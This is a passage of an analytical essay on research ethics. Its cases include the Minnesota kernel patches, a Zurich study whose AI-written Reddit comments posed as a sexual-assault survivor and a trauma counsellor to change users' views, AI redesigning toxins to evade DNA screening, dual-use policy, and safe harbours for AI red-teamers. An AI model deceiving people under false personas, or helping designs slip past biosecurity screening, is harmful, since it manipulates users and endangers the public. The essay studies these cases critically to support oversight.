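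- **Respect for persons** means that people should take part voluntarily and with informed consent. Researchers should also consider people who are not the target of a study but whom it affects.
- **Beneficence** means working out the likely harms and benefits in advance, then reducing the harms as far as possible.
- **Justice** means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and not choosing subjects merely because they are easy to reach.
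- **Respect for law and public interest** means checking that the work is legal, being open about methods and results, and accepting responsibility for what happens.

These principles apply whether or not anyone meets the legal definition of a human subject. They cover Linux users who would have run the flawed code, and they would also cover a stranger whose public photograph a team uses to test an image generator. The Minnesota study meets them poorly, because the maintainers had not consented and most of the burden fell on volunteers. Kroah-Hartman adds that the researchers used false identities when they agreed to the legal document that contributors must accept to submit code.

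The Menlo Report is only guidance, so researchers have to follow it only where a funder, university or publisher requires it. In computer security the publisher is often a conference. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, had accepted the Minnesota paper. Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, reports that two reviewers voted to accept it and two voted weakly to accept it, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. A group of security specialists then complained to the organisers, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers appeared to have experimented on human subjects. In May 2021, after the researchers had withdrawn the paper, IEEE S&P (2021) published a statement on the paper's ethics and outlined changes to how future conferences would handle such concerns.

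Conferences have since made ethics a separate part of peer review. USENIX Security, another leading conference, had a research ethics committee by 2023. When one submission that year raised serious concerns about its experiments, the organisers asked every committee member without a conflict of interest for an opinion, and discussion continued after the main reviewers' meeting. They eventually accepted the revised paper and published a statement about the ethical problems. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing interest in such practices partly to the Minnesota case and partly to an earlier study of internet censorship that may have endangered people under repressive governments.

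Conference review can cover studies that a university committee has declared outside its remit, and company research that no such committee sees. Its weakness is that reviewers usually see an experiment only after it is over. Rejecting the paper denies the researchers the reward of publication, which may deter future teams, but it doesn't undo any harm, and the finding may be lost even though people have already been subjected to the experiment. Publishing the paper with a critical statement preserves the finding but lets the researchers keep most of the reward.

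### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and can award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. This makes the forum unusually good for studying persuasion, since the opinions are real and posters report when theirs change. According to The Decoder, AI accounts run by a University of Zurich team posted 1,783 comments there over roughly four months in 2024 and 2025 and received 137 deltas. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the team did not tell the forum's moderators or users that it was posting them.

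The accounts posed as people with invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team told the moderators that it had read each comment to check for harm before posting it, which would mean that a researcher saw these identities and approved them.

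In an unpublished draft, the team compared three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments came from a model given only the post. Personalised comments came from a model also given another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The draft reported success rates of 17% for generic comments, 18% for personalised ones and 9% for the third kind, against roughly 3% for human commenters.

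These rates are difficult to interpret. Overall, 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, which is less than 8% and lower than all three rates, so the draft must have counted comments differently or left some out. Human commenters are also a weak comparison group, because many of them are joking, asking a question or joining a discussion that has already ended. Personalised and generic comments, the only comparison that doesn't involve humans, differed by one percentage point, so profiling people from their posting history seems to have added very little, though it was among the most intrusive parts of the design.

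The team revealed the experiment afterwards to the moderators, who told the forum on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator had received a warning. That approval did not protect the researchers from Reddit, whose rules they had broken. Reddit's chief legal officer called the work "improper and highly unethical" and said that the company was considering legal action, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The university then told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the results would not be published and that it was investigating.

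Unlike the Minnesota team, the Reddit researchers had consulted an ethics committee beforehand. According to the university, the committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the university held the researchers themselves responsible for how they carried out the project. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

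A binding decision would not necessarily have stopped the experiment. A committee applying the US conditions for waiving consent, for example, might think that reading one more Reddit comment poses only minimal risk. The risk looks greater if the reader has survived a sexual assault and a model wrote the comment in the voice of another survivor. In an ordinary deception study, the committee can notice such a problem by reading the actor's script. In the Zurich experiment, a model wrote the comments in reply to particular people, so a committee could not have read them beforehand. A committee reviewing this kind of work needs to approve both the general plan and limits on what the model may write, such as a ban on invented trauma.

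The university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and would coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. These changes address the breach of the forum's rules, but they do not by themselves make the committee's advice binding.

### Whether the tests had to be secret

The Minnesota researchers argued for secrecy most plainly, writing in their open letter that they could not ask the maintainers for permission, "or they would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". The Zurich team relied more on the seriousness of the threat. They told the moderators, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the topic's importance made such a study crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

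Both arguments have some merit. Real attackers don't give notice, and people who expect a trick behave differently. But a serious threat does not justify every study of it, and the Minnesota team had already shown from public records that flawed patches get through. The need for surprise is a reason not to tell the people being tested, but researchers can still tell someone else.

In gatekeeper consent, a person with authority over a setting gives permission for research there. Companies do something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader asked why the Minnesota study was any worse than these tests. Another replied that a senior manager authorises a workplace test, and that employees normally accept security monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems.

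For Linux, the researchers could have asked one or two senior maintainers to keep the experiment secret and block any flawed patch that their colleagues approved. The other maintainers would still not have known about the test, and stopping the flawed patches would not have depended on the researchers disclosing them in time. The maintainers would also have known later which patches to distrust, which might have spared them much of the re-examination.

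Senior maintainers can give researchers access to the volunteers whose time the test would take up, but they don't employ those volunteers and have no obvious right to consent for them. The kernel's developers have since ruled out relying on senior maintainers' permission alone. Cook (2022), in *Documentation/process: Add Researcher Guidelines*, proposed new rules as a direct response to the Minnesota affair. Under the Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines*, anyone may study public code and mailing lists, but an experiment on developers requires full disclosure to them and each one's explicit agreement. The guidelines presume that developers have agreed to receive honest patches, but not deliberately flawed ones.

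The Reddit moderators would also have been worth asking. According to Administrata's *researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized ai persuasion experiment on reddit users*, they had already helped more than a dozen research teams. They might well have refused to allow false identities, but that is a poor reason not to ask. They could also have posted a notice that AI would write some comments over the next few months. Users could then have stayed away, and the notice would not have revealed which comments were artificial. The moderators could not have consented on behalf of 3.8 million users, so researchers would still have needed to limit the risks and debrief the people they had argued with.

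Researchers can also recruit people who agree to the test. Suppose a group of maintainers agrees to review patches for a year, knowing that a few will contain planted flaws. They will probably be more careful than usual, so if they still miss many of the flaws, unwarned maintainers would presumably miss at least as many. If they catch most of the flaws, the result is harder to interpret, because it might reflect the warning. The same applies to persuasion. If people who know that they may be arguing with an AI still change their minds, the finding is convincing, but a failure to persuade them would be weaker evidence about people who have no such suspicion.

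The remaining option is to use records or simulations. The Reddit moderators cited an OpenAI experiment on an offline copy of the forum as an acceptable example. A model can write replies to old posts, and paid readers can compare them with the human replies. Nobody receives a deceptive message, but the readers are not the people who held the original opinions, so they can judge only how persuasive a reply seems. Wu and Lu's historical comparison has a similar limitation, because it covers accidental flaws and a deliberate attacker would choose the hardest ones to spot. It still produced estimates of how often maintainers miss different kinds of flaw, which the three covert patches could not provide.

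The Zurich team had a better reason to need a real forum, since neither an archive nor paid readers can show whether strangers will give up opinions they sincerely hold. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the experiment as unethical but still defend this broader kind of research. The need for a real forum does not justify every deception the team used, however. The team could have tested AI arguments without letting the model claim to be a trauma counsellor or a survivor of assault. It could have studied how much false identities add to persuasion separately, with volunteers who had agreed to be misled.

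## Toxic molecules and proteins designed on a computer

Two teams used AI to design toxic molecules and altered versions of toxic proteins, working entirely on computers. Unlike the Minnesota and Zurich teams, which put their human subjects at risk, they experimented on nobody. The risk came from what somebody else could do with the designs or the method.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

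Every two years Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps organize a conference on new science that could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, was invited to explain how someone could misuse AI in its field. Ekins wrote the resulting paper with Fabio Urbina and two others in 2022, and *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* combines it with his later comments. The team admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

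The researchers began with a thought exercise about whether AI could design toxic molecules, then tested the idea with their company's software. The software normally favours molecules that should treat a disease and avoids those it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than known weapons. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina told Scientific American that it "felt a little surreal" because the work was so similar to designing medicines.

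Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but did not show that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" when the world already has plenty of them. Those existing weapons are a good reason to doubt that the new molecules would help an attacker much, but they don't make the software harder to redirect.

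The team probably didn't need 40,000 candidates to make this point. A few known weapons among the results would have been better evidence than thousands of new molecules, because chemists already know that those weapons are toxic. The other candidates added little to the warning, and a stored list of them would be a target for theft.

Every check that Ekins describes came after the team had designed the molecules. Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before the team submitted it. The team left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the team. *AI in drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023) also mentions guidance from arms-control experts. Under the heading "What was missing?", Ekins lists only these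 late, improvised checks. He has since called for oversight of computational work and for researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start, including whether to do the work at all.

An ethics committee would have been little help because the study had no human subjects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was better placed to intervene. According to the paper, NIH grants had funded development of the company's software, so NIH could have made some form of review a condition of the money.

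### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Laboratories that want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen each order with software that looks for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could rewrite a toxic protein so that it would probably still work but the software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

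Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann started with the toxin ricin. They tested their designs with the cooperation of senior managers at DNA companies, and virtually all of the designs passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team then tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, which the companies' software did not catch consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers and software makers developed a fix, after which screening flagged 97% of the variants, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026).

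The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants that passed would have been toxic. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* reports the improvement for the variants most likely to keep working, which are the ones that matter. But the main finding doesn't depend on a prediction the way Urbina's new molecules do, because the team was testing the screening software and could see directly whether it flagged an order. The team also had a better reason than Urbina to generate many designs, because they were measuring a detection rate and needed to know whether the fix worked on different proteins.

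The 97% figure does not measure how often the improved software stops harmless orders. False alarms are a problem in this field. *Red-teaming as an imperative* describes a separate study of a widely used sequence-matching tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to dangerous sequences.

Unlike the Minnesota team, Horvitz and Wittmann could run a realistic test without deceiving anyone, because software performs the same whether or not its owner knows about the test. They also told the people who could repair the flaw long before they told the public. When they brought a first paper to a workshop in October 2023, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that stayed confidential for about two years, including ten months of work with partners on test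 methods and fixes. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025, after DNA companies had widely adopted the fix.

This followed the practice in computer security of keeping a flaw secret until a repair is available. The team still had to decide whom to tell in the meantime, and they reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. That is sensible for a small group of specialists who know each other but harder to apply when thousands of strangers have the skills.

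### Tiered release of the findings

Other scientists normally need a study's data and methods to check its results, but publishing them in this case could help someone evade screening. According to The Tech, Science rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it.

The solution was tiered access, in which the public can read the paper but has to apply for the sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) runs the system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, announced the launch of IBBIS in 2024 as an independent organisation with its headquarters in Geneva, as NTI (2024) explains. Access works as follows:

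1. A researcher gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
4. IBBIS releases material from the appropriate tier. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, and the highest contains the most critical software.

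Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. IBBIS can release material more widely once it becomes less dangerous, and can pass the task to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system.

Tiered access is better than publishing a vague paper that nobody can check or irreversibly releasing everything. But it relies heavily on the committee's judgement, and a leaked file can't be retrieved even if the recipient signed a promise. IBBIS is also not entirely separate from the study, since one of its staff co-wrote the paper and Microsoft funds the work. An independent critic who wanted the data might reasonably prefer a different gatekeeper.

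Researchers who test AI for other harms could use the same system for prompts, methods and modified models. The system is less suitable for sexual deepfakes, because showing an image to vetted scientists still exposes the person in it to strangers. With deepfakes, researchers should usually restrict access to the method and delete the image.

### How biologists review dangerous research

Biologists call research "dual use" when the same knowledge can help people or harm them. A new way to alter a virus might lead to a vaccine or a weapon. In a 2004 report, the US National Research Council recommended reviewing the most worrying experiments, and the government introduced a series of policies starting in 2012.

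Most of these policies work through funding, so a university that breaks the rules usually risks losing its grants rather than a criminal conviction. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. A partial exception is a programme that controls who can possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. Otherwise, federal policy does not cover most privately funded research.

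Institutional biosafety committees provide a more routine check. They approve laboratory work with engineered genetic material and make sure researchers use suitable containment, from basic precautions to sealed high-security laboratories. NIH requires them at institutions that do such work with its support. In August 2026 it proposed extending the rules to other hazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would also require an institution with any NIH funding to apply the rules to its privately funded projects.

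The draft would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk experiments and require institutions to post all their incident reports online, according to a comparison of the current and proposed rules by NIH (2026). However, it covers only research "in laboratory settings". A biosafety committee would not have reviewed Urbina's molecules or Microsoft's proteins, because they existed only as computer designs.

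### US policy since May 2025

The government had planned for a broader dual-use policy to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The order called for a replacement policy within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one.

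The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on pathogens and toxins that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or evade detection. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one depends on the work's likely consequences.

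The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls, or might fall, into the banned category. If it might, the researcher and an internal committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences weigh its risks and benefits before applying for funding. If an agency considers funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep it out of the banned category. A single national panel of officials and experts then reviews these documents and should make a recommendation within 90 days. The internal committee checks approved projects at least once a year.

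Researchers who discover that their work may have gone beyond what is permitted must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. They or their institution can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national panel may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raised no concern.

The policy lets researchers doing purely computational work develop models and software, and even "design novel forms of biological agents", unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to physically make a design that could meet the definition. This largely continues the earlier approach. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) notes that the 2024 policy didn't cover computational work, although the government encouraged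 institutions to oversee it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will now monitor developments in AI and biology.

Neither design study would therefore be subject to mandatory review today. The nerve agents would be exempt for a second reason, since the policy covers microorganisms and toxins of biological origin, not synthetic chemicals. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) notes that discussions of dual use have largely focused on biology and advanced AI, although chemistry may pose risks too.

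The policy could apply if a federally funded laboratory tried to continue the protein study. The obvious next step is to make some variants and test whether they are still toxic. But ricin is a biological toxin, and a working version that passes DNA screening might count as one that evades detection. The government could refuse to fund that experiment even though its purpose is to improve screening. Researchers could reply that, under the policy, reviewers are supposed to weigh the value of medical countermeasures, but it isn't clear that screening software is one.

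One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, but another allows 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that suspended projects will remain on hold until the guidance and the national panel are in place.

### What the result would let others do

Human-subjects committees protect the people in a study and, under the Common Rule, should not weigh the long-range effects of applying its findings. Dual-use reviewers start with those effects by asking what someone else could do with the result. The 2026 policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", so knowledge alone can count as a danger.

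That question is the right one for Urbina's experiment, which put nobody at risk unless someone misused it. Asking it would also improve the review of deepfake research, since a committee could consider whether harassers would use a published method. But it would be a poor substitute for human-subjects review. A team could make a sexual image of a stranger, keep it on a secure computer and publish nothing that would help anyone misuse the method. A dual-use reviewer would find little to object to, even if the stranger objected strongly. Harmful-output tests that depict real people therefore need both kinds of review.

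Biology's rules also start too late for AI, because they apply only once someone plans to make a physical agent. By then, a dangerous design may already exist and may have spread. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) proposes reviewing risks and benefits before developers build biological AI models. This would catch some problems, but it might have missed the one Urbina's team found, because the company built its software to find medicines and a reviewer could easily have approved it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes checking who uses the riskier tools. That would deter some strangers, but Urbina's team were legitimate scientists using their own software.

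A short review of particular experiments therefore still seems necessary. It could apply only when researchers deliberately ask a model for something dangerous, which would exempt ordinary drug design. The reviewers could ask how many designs the test needs, where the team will store them and who should hear about a flaw first.

### Objections to dual-use review

Researchers complain that they can't tell in advance which experiments the 2026 policy forbids. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will cause confusion. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will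 discourage infectious-disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The government replies in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with "a single, clear standard". This is only partly convincing. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, but it covers anything with a "non-trivial" likelihood, and sensible experts could disagree about what that means. However, a fixed list of known agents could miss new ones, much as the software in the protein study, which looked for known sequences, missed proteins that AI had rewritten. Worked examples of permitted and forbidden experiments would probably help researchers more than a return to lists.

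Another objection is that the rules could delay research. Experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that advises the US government, accepted that an earlier proposal could slow research but considered weak rules the greater danger. The 2026 policy allows a 30-day review for emergencies and matters critical to national security.

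A 90-day review is tolerable for a laboratory project that will last years, and it is short compared with the two years that Microsoft's team kept its findings confidential. But it would seriously hinder testing of an AI model that the developer may replace before the review ends. Any review of computational tests would have to be much faster, perhaps with standing approval for routine tests.

Critics also doubt the reviewers. *New USG DURC policy*, by Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls, objected that the 2024 policy relied on a risk assessment by the researcher and approval by a committee at the same institution. It contrasted this with an earlier government-commissioned study of such risks, which was more than 1,000 pages long. The 2026 policy addresses part of this criticism by adding the national panel and barring reviewers with conflicts of interest.

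It does less to ensure that reviewers understand AI. The internal committees need expertise in the life sciences. The national panel's required fields include cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement but not machine learning, though the panel may add others. This matters little while the rules don't cover computational work. If the government extends them to it, reviewers will need to judge what a model can do and how much a result would help an attacker. Many of the people with that expertise are employed by the companies that build the models, so the most knowledgeable reviewers may also have the most obvious conflicts of interest.

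## AI companies' promises not to punish outside testers

Researchers who don't work for an AI company are freer to criticise its models, but they usually need an account with the company to test them. The company's terms of service usually forbid such tests, and it can close the account, often without giving a reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to punish people who test in good faith by closing their accounts or enforcing these terms against them.

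The 23 authors published their proposal in March 2024 with an open letter that more than 350 people signed, according to Stanford HAI. The proposal covers models already available to the public, not the testing that companies arrange before release.

### Evidence that company rules discourage testing

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Cohere and the image generator Midjourney. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they blocked a request.

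Some companies promised not to sue outside researchers, but these promises mostly covered finding traditional security flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. A tester who found a way to read strangers' chats could therefore have more protection than one who found that a chatbot would write hate speech.

A company's policies don't show how often it enforces them. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, but also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of public-interest researchers, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, but it names the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors, who helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning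 or explanation. Such suspensions can cost researchers hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open a new account.

The remaining evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers choosing milder tests, such as testing text rather than images, because they didn't know how a company would react. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts. Those in the discussions also had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's research programmes.

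The authors admit that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to do safety research at all, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the authors would benefit from the protection they propose, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The evidence shows that company rules deter some research, but it isn't good enough to estimate how much.

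*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the companies as "implicitly threatening" to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. Testers can avoid this threat by using a model that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because they don't need an account that could be closed. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason for Llama's popularity with researchers. Testers of ChatGPT or Midjourney don't have this option, because those systems run on the companies' own computers.

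### The legal safe harbour

The proposal has two parts. In the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, meaning its published rules for finding and reporting flaws. The company makes four specific commitments:

- It won't claim that the tester broke US copyright law by getting round technical protections.
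- It will treat the research as "authorized" under US hacking law.
- It will waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research.
- If somebody else takes legal action against the tester, it will take steps to make known that the tester acted in good faith.

The commitments on copyright and hacking are necessary because a company that waived only its terms of service could still sue testers under copyright or anti-hacking law. The waiver would protect a tester who makes a forbidden image to demonstrate a flaw, but the tester would lose that protection by going on to sell such images.

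The promise applies to "anyone", so a student or journalist would qualify without belonging to a university. It also covers every kind of output the company's usage policy forbids, which would include hate speech and sexual deepfakes as well as security flaws.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company would be judging someone who may have just embarrassed it. Even if it judged fairly, testers could not know beforehand how it would decide, and a promise that the company can escape by disagreeing with them gives them little assurance.

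The proposal would instead let a tester ask a court to consider their conduct, such as whether they stayed within the rules and reported the flaw promptly. Few testers could afford a long court case, but a company that expected to lose would have less reason to start one.

### The technical safe harbour

A company that never sues anyone can still end a project by closing an account. The technical safe harbour addresses this. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and makes four more commitments:

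- It won't restrict research because the findings may be against its interests.
- It will run a research access programme in which independent reviewers assess proposals openly and promptly.
- It will offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse.
- It will restore an account if it turns out to have penalised good-faith research.

A promise of "reasonable efforts" is weaker than the flat promise not to sue, but it is probably as much as a company can offer. Automated misuse detection picks up only a series of forbidden requests, and a careful tester's may look just like a harasser's.

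One solution is delegated access. The company gives a university, public body or non-profit a set of API keys, codes that identify who is sending requests to a model. The organisation decides which researchers may use them and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta, as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already shares AI companies' resources with researchers. They warn that delegation would achieve little if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics.

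The other solution is an appeals process, which the authors combine with registration before the test:

1. The researcher registers their name, API key, institution, timetable and research topic, including any forbidden subjects they plan to test.
2. If the company later flags the account, it looks for a registration. If there isn't one, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the forbidden requests match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
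4. If the company is still concerned, it can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision in about 30 days.

This would suit a university team, but it is much narrower than the promise not to sue "anyone". A freelance reporter, a hobbyist or Southen, whose case is one of the main examples of the problem, might have no recognised institution to vouch for them.

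Registration also lets the company know about tests in advance. The software's owners knew about the test in the DNA-screening study too, but this didn't matter because they had no reason to change the software for the testers alone. An AI company could quietly make its model more cautious for registered accounts, and the results would then be poor evidence of what other customers receive. Delegated access reduces this risk if the university keeps the research plan and the company sees only the key. The university could also send some of the same requests from an ordinary account and compare the answers, provided the company's promise covers that account as well.

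### What testers would have to do in return

Under the proposal, testers must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for its users. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

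These duties come from computer security, where a careless tester mostly endangers the system and its users, and they fit harmful-output testing less well. Suppose a team checking whether an image generator will undress people makes 300 sexual images of a stranger, reports the flaw the next morning and tells nobody else. The team has damaged no system and taken no customer's data. The company could argue that the team violated the stranger's privacy, but it is unclear whether making such images from a public photograph counts as a privacy violation under these duties.

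For tests that depict people, a company could fix this by requiring testers to use photographs of consenting adults, stop at the first confirmed failure, and delete the image by a set date. Anthropic's security rules already contain something close to the stopping requirement, since testers may not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists.

### Crimes and claims that a company cannot waive

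A company that offers the legal safe harbour gives up only its own claims, as with any contractual waiver. Longpre and colleagues accept that it doesn't protect researchers from criminal liability. They recommend that governments deal with this separately, by statute or through a policy like the US Justice Department's 2022 statement on good-faith security research.

A person depicted in a test output can still sue, even if the AI company tells the court that the testers meant well. Other businesses can sue too. Many apps run on another company's model, and the app maker's promise doesn't bind that company.

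How much a company's promise not to punish testers protects them depends on the material they produce. Much of the text that usage policies forbid is legal to write, at least in the United States, so the company's own penalties may be the main risk to a tester. For sexual images of real people, prosecution and lawsuits are far more serious than a closed account, and the company can't prevent either. A tester who assumes that the "safe harbour" on a company's website covers such images could end up facing both.

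### HackerOne's standard promise

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the authors' announcement of the open letter, notes that the scope of this protection remained somewhat ambiguous. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if testers reported the results, but did not explicitly promise them legal protection.

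*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by the researchers who made the proposal, covers how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) for other companies, cites the paper among the recommendations that its own safe harbour follows. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced that its customers can adopt a ready-made promise to people who test their AI systems.

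A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report testers for good-faith AI research, and to waive terms of service that would interfere with it. If someone else sues a tester, the company will state that the research was in good faith, provided the tester asks and the company has the information.

Good-faith AI research means testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and using the results mainly to improve safety or security. Conduct that may fall outside this definition includes withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product.

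The term "unintended outcome" is broad enough to cover most harmful outputs. The requirement to avoid harm to individuals also gives people shown in outputs some protection that the 2024 duties lack, because a tester who makes a sexual image of a stranger would struggle to show that the test was designed to avoid harming anyone.

The statement gives testers a legal safe harbour but little of the technical safe harbour that would protect their accounts. A company that has waived its terms would find it harder to justify banning a tester for breaking them, but the statement includes no appeals process and no commitment to restore accounts.

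HackerOne's guidance says that an organisation shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The guidance also says that a company can't remove protection retroactively. These principles are sensible, but they are not in the statement itself, and HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over how to read the standards.

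HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default for new programmes, but customers must choose to adopt the AI version. Only HackerOne's staff can then turn it off, which at least prevents a company from immediately withdrawing the promise when it receives an unwelcome report. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for clearer guidance, but a private company's standard text can't protect researchers from prosecution where that policy doesn't apply.

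### The European Union's code of practice

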